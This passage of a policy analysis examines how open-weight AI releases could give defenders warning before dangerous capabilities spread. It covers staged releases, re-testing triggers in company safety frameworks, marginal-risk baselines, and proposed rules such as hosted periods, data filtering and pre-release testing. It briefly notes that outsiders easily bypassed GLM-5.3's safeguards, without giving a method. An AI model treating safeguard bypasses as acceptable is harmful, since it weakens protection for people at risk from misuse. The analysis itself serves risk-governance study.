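Fraud also shows up fairly quickly, because victims lose money and complain to their banks. Some schemes take longer to surface, such as "pig-butchering", in which a swindler builds a false relationship with the victim over weeks or months before taking the money. Saxe expects criminals to use fine-tuned open-weight models for this. Ransomware gangs demand payment openly, but only after they have broken in, spread through the network and prepared the attack.

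A short quiet period gives some evidence of safety from harms that are fast and visible. Suppose attackers need two weeks to prepare, a dangerous model then leads to one serious fraud a month, and investigators trace half of these frauds to the model. Two quiet months would then lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 30% to 17% before the next model ships. The developer could reasonably use that result in its next release decision, but only to assess the risk of fraud.

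Spies, by contrast, succeed by staying unnoticed. The Hacker News reports that in one of the ARTEX break-ins, the agents used keys unchanged since 2022 to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's email. An organisation can have its email read this way and never find out. A government that uses an open-weight model to find unknown flaws may also keep them for years before using one.

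Biological harm is the slowest to appear, and it is the field where Mark Zuckerberg proposed in August 2026 to adjust if harmful examples begin to emerge. Even if AI helped a group prepare an attack in only two years, a developer releasing a model every two months would publish twelve more before the absence of attacks was any evidence of safety.

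## Do frequent small releases give real observation points or false reassurance?

A developer that releases a model every two months learns almost nothing from seeing no incidents since its last release, because attackers may need more than two months to put a model to use. But some of the other reasons for favouring small, frequent releases hold even if nobody ever traces an incident to a model.

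### The case for small steps

The best-known staged release of an AI model is that of OpenAI's GPT-2, which wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse, so in February 2019 it published the weights of only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the larger versions in May, August and November, ending with 1.5 billion parameters. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the nine months gave OpenAI time to use findings from smaller models in decisions about larger ones, and gave everyone else time to adapt.

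OpenAI used the time for research on risks and detection. In May it published sample text from all four versions, so researchers could train detectors on the output of models that nobody could yet download. Four universities and institutes agreed to study misuse, detection and bias. The Cornell team reported that increasing model size brought diminishing gains in fooling human readers. Staff who monitored public forums found people discussing misuse, but only a few explicit plans and no working code.

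Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand what is happening and to write rules while the stakes are still fairly low. He also argued that releasing weaker systems first avoids situations in which society has only one chance to get things right. He added that OpenAI would change course if the harms of continued deployment outweighed the benefits.

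Small steps also limit the damage when a warning fails. In the earlier base case with no safety margin, the model that sets off the alarm is three to four months of progress past the danger threshold with monthly releases, and up to nine months past it with releases every six months. The difference matters a lot if harm grows steadily with capability, as it may in hacking, where a slightly stronger model finds slightly more flaws. It matters less if the harm comes all at once, because a model that can barely help a novice make a dangerous virus is already a disaster.

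Forecasters benefit too. Suppose each test score has a random error of one month of progress. A forecaster who fits a straight line to scores taken at times tᵢ, with average time t̄, can estimate the pace of progress with a standard error of:

σ / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Releasing a model every six months for a year gives three scores, and the standard error of the estimated pace of progress is about 12% of the pace. Monthly releases give 13 scores and reduce the error to about 7%. However, more scores don't correct the elicitation shortfall. If every score is too low by two months of progress, the fitted line has the right slope, but the forecaster will expect the dangerous model two months later than it arrives.

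Open releases can also give defenders practice. In April 2026 Lambert argued in Interconnects that strong open models close to the threshold make the danger easier to assess, because so few organisations could use Mythos itself. He also suggested that organisations might fine-tune such models to harden their own software. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in, which shows that the defensive benefit is real. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told reporters that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called that overstated and said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

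### What GPT-2 had that today's releases lack

When OpenAI published the smallest GPT-2, it had already trained the largest, so it knew how big the remaining steps were. It could let outsiders study the larger versions and could have kept the last one private indefinitely. An institute that tests an open-weight model today usually knows nothing about the next one, which may come from a different company.

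Even in 2019 OpenAI didn't fully control GPT-2's release schedule. A student at the Technical University of Munich and a group of students at Brown University independently reproduced the model. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group released its version, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described and released the smaller version. They also accepted that their monitoring could have missed skilled criminals and governments.

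Leaks can also cut the stages short. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The hosted periods of 2026 lasted 11 to 14 days.

Altman's argument also fits closed models better than open ones. OpenAI can change or withdraw a closed model that causes problems, but with an open-weight model it can apply what it learns only to the next release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reflects this difference. It treats publishing weights as a change that can make earlier assessments obsolete, and it calls for fine-tuning the model during testing if the weights will be public, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. OpenAI still calls past deployments an important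 source of information about existing risks, but it acknowledges that new kinds of severe harm may require safeguards before they first occur.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, sees big advantages in iterative deployment but warns that it may fail in the most dangerous situations, when something discontinuous happens. Frequent releases don't guarantee small steps, as Z.ai's jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed.

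### How five small steps become one large one

Smaller steps create a different problem if testers always compare a model with the one before it. Suppose a company re-tests only when a model's effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) has at least doubled. It tests its first model thoroughly, then releases five more, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before.

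| Release | Compute relative to the first model | Compute relative to the previous release | Compute relative to the last model tested | Tested if the company counts from the last model tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | No |
| 2 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | Yes |
| 3 | 3.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | No |
| 4 | 5.1 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | Yes |
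| 5 | 7.6 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | No |

If the company measures compute growth from the previous release, it never tests again, even though compute has grown 7.6 times, and it could continue this way indefinitely. If it measures from the last model it tested, it can never release an untested model with twice that model's compute. A fourfold trigger measured the same way would require the next test at the fourth release, and a sixfold trigger at the fifth.

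### Did the AI companies count from the right model?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all once had triggers of this kind, and none of them told staff to count from the previous release.

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. A critical post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (Responsible Scaling Policy), called the October 2024 revision weaker, partly because it extended the three-month interval to six. But the revised rule made clear which earlier model to use for comparison. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff compared each model with "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". A new assessment was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of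 accumulated improvements.

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to test its models often enough to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. It didn't specify which model the doubling was measured from. But OpenAI also promised to evaluate all its frontier models, so a series of small releases could not have avoided testing. Google DeepMind's first safety framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, but it didn't specify a starting model either.

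The bigger weakness was relying on compute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training and used elapsed time for later improvements because it had no better measure. GLM-5.3 shared its base model with GLM-5.2 and came out less than three months later. If Anthropic's 2025 rule had applied to Z.ai, and GLM-5.2 had been the last model tested, GLM-5.3 would probably have met neither the compute trigger nor the time trigger. A company officer could still have ordered a full assessment at their discretion.

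All three companies have since dropped the multiples:

| Company | Old trigger | Counted from | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 times | The last model fully assessed, in the 2025 version | A risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of any "significantly more capable" public model |
| OpenAI | 2 times | Not stated | Tests of every frontier model, and of smaller updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains |
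| Google DeepMind | 6 times | Not stated | An alert line set below each critical capability |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company compares a new model with all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. This keeps the baseline from rising with each release, but the company no longer gives a number for how large a difference counts as significant. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a model fine-tuned or distilled from one that stayed below its "High" level, unless there is reason to suspect a large gain, which a company may never find if it doesn't test the update. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document that covers legal requirements, keeps these 2025 rules in use.

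Google DeepMind measures how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability rather than how far it has advanced beyond an older model. According to the policy text quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company assesses each new frontier model before or at its first external deployment and may test more often if progress speeds up. Under this rule, small steps can't hide growth in capability as long as the alert threshold stays fixed.

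Z.ai has now endorsed a trigger for re-testing that would have covered GLM-5.3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the company wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends re-testing whenever training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or the form of release change materially. It also warns that small increases in risk can compound across releases even when each release looks acceptable. A developer could still call every change immaterial, so comparing new releases with an old, fully tested model remains useful.

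### Marginal risk and the baseline that moves

The same problem arises when people measure risk instead of compute. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) popularised judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the danger they add to what already exists. For example, withholding an open model that only repeats what is on Wikipedia does not make anyone safer.

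Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for analysing the added risk from open models. The first three are to identify the threat and who is behind it, describe the risk that exists without open models, and list the existing defences. The next three are to look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could reduce it, and state the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven misuse studies and found that six left out part of this analysis.

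When they applied the steps, they found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce. They judged the risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. In February 2024 they knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They expected such judgements to change as models improved, so a low estimate from 2024 does little to support a release in late 2026.

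Frequent small releases can give false reassurance when each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose there would be 100 serious cyberattacks a year without open-weight models, and each new leading model increases the number by 10%. A government that allows any release adding less than 15% to the current number would approve every one. After eight releases, there would be 214 attacks a year. At 2026's average of one new leading open-weight model every seven weeks, that would take a little over a year. If the government instead allowed no more than 50 attacks a year above the original 100, the fifth release would break the limit.

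*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice of comparing each open-weight release with the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites work by Alaga and Chen on a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it. These arguments show that a series of small marginal estimates can't rule out a rise in total risk, but they don't establish that risk is rising, or by how much.

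Expressing marginal risk as a percentage makes this problem worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which generally favours marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks, points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also raises the question of whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models. If it does, a company can justify each release by pointing to the danger it created with the last one. If the baseline also includes the models rivals are expected to release, every company can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

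### Why a fixed baseline isn't enough either

Fixing the baseline at a past date stops it from drifting. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares biological and chemical assistance with the tools available in 2021, and for one of its biological and chemical thresholds Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But these baselines leave out newer tools that attackers already have. A weaker new model with the same skills as GLM-5.3 might look very dangerous against a 2021 baseline. Since anyone can already download GLM-5.3, blocking the new model would prevent few attacks, and it would deprive hospitals and researchers of that model.

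This reply is right about a single release, but it doesn't address how much more dangerous the world has become or whether defences have kept up. Officials need a moving baseline to estimate what withholding a given model would achieve, and a fixed one to track total risk. If they use only the moving baseline, they will approve each release on reasonable grounds and may never see that total risk has doubled.

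Both companies allow arguments from a moving baseline but limit them. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to acknowledge high absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision.

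The moving baseline is also easy to set too high. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models and lighter measures for those well below them. They combine this with fixed red lines for unacceptable outcomes. Open models have usually trailed closed ones by several months, so without the red lines they could become more dangerous every year and still qualify for lighter measures, as long as closed models improved equally fast.

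Criminals can't always use a closed model's full capability. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Attackers get around some closed models' safeguards, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safe. But a baseline that assumes everyone can already use Opus 4.7's full ability understates the risk GLM-5.2 adds.

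### When does a release count as an observation point?

More frequent releases make the length of warning more consistent but don't increase it on average. People can learn from these releases only if four conditions hold.

For a release to give a useful observation point, testers need to publish their results before the next model ships. Otherwise the results describe a model that attackers may already have replaced. In spring 2026, raesene logged five Chinese models in under eight weeks. An institute that needs 20 days per model and tests one at a time could have finished only two of them in that period. If models ship more often than every 20 days, the extra releases don't give the institute any more observations.

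Small steps between releases are harder for a test to detect. Suppose models gain 30 percentage points on CAISI's CTF-Archive test over ten releases of three points each. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 4.2 points, so each step has only about a one-in-ten chance of showing up as a clear change. A tester who compares each model with its predecessor could report "no clear difference" nearly every time. If the tester compares each new model with the first one instead, the growth will probably be clear by the fourth release.

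**The test doesn't share its errors with earlier tests.** Suppose a dangerous skill is present in five successive models, and a test has a 20% chance of missing it. If the errors are independent, all five tests miss it only 0.03% of the time. If the same faulty method causes every miss, the chance is still 20%, and five clean results are no more evidence than one. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee acknowledged that the company's tests had significantly understated what its models could do, but added that the models were far enough from the thresholds for this not to matter. That was a reasonable defence at the time, but every further release with the same tests brings the models closer to the thresholds.

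**Someone would act on the result.** Before the test, a person with the power to delay a release or start repairs needs to decide roughly what score would make them do so. Otherwise, a bad result leads only to more monitoring.

Two open-weight releases from the summer of 2026 meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Official result before the next leading model's weights | Yes, by 36 days | Yes, by about 48 days |
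| Step large enough to detect | Yes: 8 points on ExploitBench, where testers can detect about 4 | Yes: about 30 points on the same test |
| Errors not shared with earlier tests | Only partly | Mostly, but some of the evidence came late |
| Someone would act | No public commitment | Z.ai did, before publishing the weights |

Kimi K3 had the quickest official assessment relative to the release of its weights. But UK AISI and CAISI estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, using the same 41 public flaws as for GLM-5.2. If results on those flaws were misleading for one model, they were probably misleading for the other. UK AISI's test on a simulated company network provided some separate evidence. No government or company had announced a score at which it would try to stop the release, and Moonshot AI had already set the release date.

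K3's test result was also accurate but could mislead. Testers correctly found that it was far behind the best closed models at writing exploits. But anyone who took its 8-point gain as the normal step size would have expected several more releases before an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview on that test. The next leading model came close five weeks after the K3 result, with a gain of 22 points.

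GLM-5.3 had much more varied testing. CAISI and the Japanese institute used ExploitBench, but Irregular ran its own simulated attacks, and Ament and colleagues used Firefox fixes published after the weights. The model could not have memorised those fixes, which rules out the most worrying error the tests might have shared, that GLM-5.3 was only recalling old exploits. However, Irregular's results came out only six days before the deadline for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and the Firefox work continued until late October. Moonshot AI's board would have had CAISI's September score in good time, but little chance to use the later evidence.

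GLM-5.3 is also the clearer case of a developer acting on test results. Tse and colleagues report that Z.ai first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The company had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so this staged release was a real change in practice. But Z.ai acted on its own results, before any official tester had reported, and outsiders later bypassed the safeguards easily.

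CAISI's result had no such visible effect. Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights in November as planned. The company said it had cut hacking data before the release, but it is unclear whether GLM-5.3's scores influenced that decision.

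## Which release rules would lengthen the warning?

Two open-weight developers tried new release rules in the second half of 2026. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot AI removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Neither step gave outsiders much extra warning. A longer delay would have given more, and companies and legislators have proposed other rules that would change different parts of the warning-time formula.

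### An alarm below the danger threshold

Setting the alarm lower increases M, the safety margin. AI companies usually write such alarms as if-then commitments, which require the developer to add protections or withhold the model if a test shows a certain capability.

Anthropic's original policy of 2023 set the alarm a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level and required a test at every fourfold increase. A model that fell just short of the alarm in one test would still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level at the next. That remaining margin had to cover all the error in the tests, and it was too small, because most of the cheap techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed the same year improved models more than a fivefold increase in compute would.

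Later rules mostly don't specify how large the safety margin should be. Google DeepMind promises a buffer without explaining its size. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires companies that sign it to include a margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test, but each company decides how large to make it.

A better way to choose the margin is to work backwards from the response time. Suppose officials had decided early in 2026 that a model as good at writing exploits as GLM-5.3 was too dangerous to publish. An alarm set at Kimi K3's level would have given them 36 days between the official result and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Lowering it to GLM-5.2's level would have given them 42 days. Lowering it to DeepSeek V4 Pro's level would have given them 119 days, but they would have had to raise the alarm over a model that CAISI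 placed eight months behind the best closed models.

A wide margin does little harm if the alarm only starts a programme of repairs, because nobody loses access to a model. It does more harm if the alarm stops publication. A ban triggered at V4 Pro's level would also have kept GLM-5.2 private, and Hugging Face could not have used that model to investigate its break-in.

Some proposed laws have no margin. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which a judge could halt a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Halting a model at that point might be early enough if it is closed, because its developer can withdraw it. But in the base case for open weights, an alarm with no margin comes about three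 months after the release of the dangerous weights.

Competition can also reduce a margin. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* criticises a clause in an earlier Anthropic policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a rival without adequate safeguards neared or passed a capability threshold.

### Hosted access before the weights

A hosted period delays the public release of the weights, but testers can still start on launch day, so each day it lasts adds a day of warning. The hosted period also lets people test the dangerous model itself, which matters when the step up from the previous model is so large that no earlier model set off the alarm.

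Axios reported that Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3 and offered to have a GLM model scan open-source code for flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which continue to require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

Two weeks is long enough for a lot of automated testing. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes ten attempts by Kimi K3 at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each. The Japanese institute's run of ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 took about three days.

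Malicious fine-tuning, which OpenAI used on gpt-oss, is the most useful test for an open-weight model, but it is harder to fit into a hosted period because it requires the weights or the developer's help. An outside tester with only hosted access can't find out what attackers could turn the model into. A hosted period would be more useful if the developer gave one or two institutes a private copy of the weights. Laboratory trials with human participants would take longer than any hosted period yet tried.

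All three official results on models with a hosted period came within 46 days of launch. A 60-day hosted period would have covered them and left at least two weeks for a decision. But a new leading open-weight model appeared about every seven weeks in 2026, so a developer that waited 60 days would often publish its weights after a rival had launched a stronger model. This gives every developer a commercial reason to cut the period short.

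How the publication date is set matters as much as the length of the delay. If the developer fixes the date at launch, as Moonshot AI did for both K3 and K3.1 Pro, defenders can learn from a test result how long they have left, but the result puts little pressure on the developer. Making publication depend on the result would fix this, if someone had chosen the failing score beforehand.

### Removing dangerous material from training

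Moonshot AI noticed that K3.1 Pro got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during post-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the company's response. Moonshot traced the skill to security content in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before making the public version, but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

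Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin gives K3's score as 33.3%.

The odds of success rose by a factor of 19 from K3 to the unfiltered version, and filtering then cut them by a factor of 2.2. On a logarithmic scale, filtering removed about 27% of the gain. Moonshot released the two models' weights about 100 days apart, so it held back roughly a month of its own progress. This estimate is rough because scores near 90% leave little room to measure further gains.

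Even that month helped defenders less than it might seem. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%, so an attacker could get more of this skill from that model. Moonshot had also said its model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. UK AISI's later tests showed that the filtered K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on complete attacks, so if Mythos 5 counts as one of those closed models, Moonshot's claim did not hold on that measure.

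UK AISI's result shows that a filtered model can still reach a new level of danger. UK AISI did not test the unfiltered version, so the result doesn't show that the filtering failed. Hacking is a hard case for filtering because much of the skill comes from learning to program.

Biology may be a better candidate for data filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pre-training data of small models. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, with no detectable loss of general ability. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Moonshot's filtering came after K3 had finished pre-training, so it could not work in the same way.

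Filtering can also delay the danger without lengthening the warning. If a developer filters every model, both the release that sets off the alarm and the dangerous release come about a month later, so the time between them stays the same. The warning grows only if the developer starts filtering after the alarm. If attackers can restore the skill by fine-tuning, the warning shrinks by about a month, because official testers score the filtered model while attackers use the restored one. In the formula, the missing skill becomes part of the elicitation shortfall, b.

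### Independent tests before publication

Requiring outside testing before a model's weights are released would make the evaluation delay negative. It could also reduce the shortfall if the testers had enough access. Most existing laws require less.

The EU comes closest. Its AI Act does not exempt developers who publish their weights from the duties that apply to the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator without success. The company has to report on the model to the EU's AI Office but doesn't need its approval before publishing. Mistral signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

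American state laws focus on disclosure. Those in California, New York and Illinois are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same emphasis on published frameworks in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts and in international rules. California requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

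Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). An annual audit can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but it can't examine each release when leading models come out every seven weeks. New York requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Revenue, however, is a poor measure of the danger from companies that give their models away.

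Federal rules leave the largest gap. The voluntary government review exempts American open-weight models. A separate White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Meta is one of the six companies that agreed (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), but having an auditor does not oblige it to wait for a test result before publishing a model.

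Two bills in Congress would create that obligation. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, based on the work of independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Evaluators would need to test open-weight models with their refusals removed and after hostile fine-tuning. Otherwise, a model could pass because of safeguards that its first user removes.

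The main drawback is the time required of developers and of the few people able to do such tests. A testing body that falls behind either delays harmless models or starts approving models after a quick look.

### Limits on how fast capability may grow

The SAFE AI Act could also reduce g, the rate of progress. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause that would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. In the base case, halving g doubles the usable lead from three months to six. If the release schedule stayed the same, each capability step would also be half as large.

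Some people in the AI industry support slowing its development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation that includes pacing and "speed limits" to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves, but he rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in how the rules treat open ones.

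A limit on capability itself would be hard to enforce with present tests. In simulations, even a doubling in the pace of general progress takes two to three months to detect, and by then the company has broken the limit. Regulators could more easily measure inputs such as computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the disclosures. In their example, a company cuts the share of computing power it uses to make models more capable from 64% to 19% and uses more to serve customers.

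They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway period of AI-driven AI research, by a year. That estimate is not about open-weight hacking models. A cap on total computing power could also miss a jump like GLM-5.3's, because that jump depended on the choice of training tasks.

Limits that bind only closed American developers would also shorten the warning that closed models give. Suppose open-weight models are five months of progress behind, and closed developers slow to half speed while open developers keep their pace. The open models would catch up in ten months, and after that new capabilities would no longer appear in closed models first. Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown in the United States to slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and weaker methods to steal. The size of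 this effect depends on how much of the open developers' progress comes from copying, which nobody outside those companies knows.

The draft also delays most of its measures for 18 months, although emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once. At the 2026 pace, about eleven new leading open-weight models would come out in that time. The emergency power would not supply a margin in the meantime, because it is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", as Representative Sara Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

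### A fixed wait behind closed models

Governments could instead forbid anyone to publish an open-weight model until a closed model with the same dangerous capability has been on the market for a set time. No government has adopted this rule. Among open developers, Moonshot has come closest to it, by stating that K3.1 Pro trailed closed models that were at least three months old.

A mandatory wait before open release adds warning only if it is longer than the existing lag between closed and open models. A three-month wait would not have delayed K3.1 Pro, which was already almost five months behind Mythos 5. A twelve-month wait would have kept models as strong as Mythos 5 closed until June 2027, seven months longer. On Commey's illustrative figures, that would raise the chance that defenders finish in time from about 65% to 92%.

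This rule is less sensitive to the elicitation shortfall than an alarm, because regulators would compare two models instead of measuring one against an absolute level. They would still have to choose the tests, and a developer would prefer the test on which its model performed most like an older one.

The rule also lets closed companies decide when the waiting period starts, because it never starts if a company keeps a capable model to itself. If an open-weight developer took the lead, there would be no comparable closed model to start the wait, and regulators would have to let the developer publish at once or make it wait until a competitor caught up. The rule also sets no upper limit on capability, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon could be published after a year like any other.

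### Objections from advocates of open models

Open-model advocates say that delaying releases deprives defenders of tools they need. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," Z.ai wrote when it announced GLM-5.3. Moonshot argues that open access helps teams audit old code that seldom gets a security review, and that capability should spread gradually. Giving defenders early access through a hosted service answers part of this objection. But hosted access would not have suited Hugging Face, which ran its investigation on its own hardware, and a list of vetted partners will leave out many hospitals and small software projects. The objection is modest if the hosted period lasts two months, but it becomes serious if the wait is twelve months.

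Concentration of power is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. Mark Zuckerberg's worry about one institution holding much stronger AI than everyone else applies directly to a fixed wait, which would always give closed companies a year's lead in the regulated skills. A developer could reduce the effect of the wait by publishing a filtered version early and the full model later, but Moonshot's result suggests that the filtered version would still be good at hacking. The objection doesn't apply to a safety margin that triggers only repairs, because such a margin doesn't restrict open developers.

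The hardest objection is that American rules may not bind developers abroad. All five of the leading open-weight models from April to November 2026 came from China, so a rule that bound only American developers would not have delayed any of them. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, notes that Chinese AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

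Two of those Chinese companies took precautions even though no American law required them to. That is some evidence that rules could spread, but both chose mild precautions and kept to their publication dates. Stronger rules would need governments to agree on them, or at least the Chinese government to want them for its own reasons.

### How much warning each rule buys

The table compares the rules at particular strengths, starting from the base case's usable lead of three months. The last column assumes that capability grows 1.5 times as fast, as the hacking ability of the best closed models did up to April 2026.

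| Rule | What it changes | Months added, base case | Months added, faster progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-month wait behind closed models, where the lag is now five months | Date of publication | 7 | 7 |
| Safety margin doubled from six months of progress to twelve | Margin | 6 | 4 |
| Rate of progress halved | Rate of progress and capability step | 3 | 2 |
| Independent tests that take 46 days before publication and halve the shortfall | Evaluation delay and test error | 2.5 | 2.2 |
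| Two months of hosted access | Evaluation delay | 2 | 2 |
| Filtering as strong as Moonshot's | Capability of the released model | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |

The ranking depends partly on the strength chosen for each rule. A three-month wait would rank last, and a six-month hosted period would match the doubled margin in the base case. Some of the gains overlap. Testers can work during the hosted period, so those two rules together add three months in the base case rather than four and a half. The gains from a wider margin and a hosted period do add up, to eight months, because the margin triggers the alarm earlier and the hosted period delays publication.

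The case for rules written in calendar time is stronger when progress is faster. If capability grew at three times the base rate, doubling the margin would add only two months of warning, the same as the hosted period. A single very large step would strengthen the case further, because it could cross the whole margin at once, while testers with access before publication would still have a chance to catch the model.

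A developer that ignores the rules can skip the hosted period, the tests, the filtering and the wait, but it can't stop an institute from testing its earlier open-weight models and sounding an alarm at a lower score. This wider margin therefore keeps most of its value when only some countries cooperate, as long as the developer has released an open-weight model before.

The ranking of the rules also depends on the response. A board that needs a week to cancel a launch gains most from tests before publication, because they examine the model it is about to release. In the base case, none of the smaller rules alone gives defenders six months of warning after subtracting the typical 20-day evaluation delay. Defenders who need that long would need the wider margin or the long wait. Of these two, they could adopt only the wider margin without the developers' consent.
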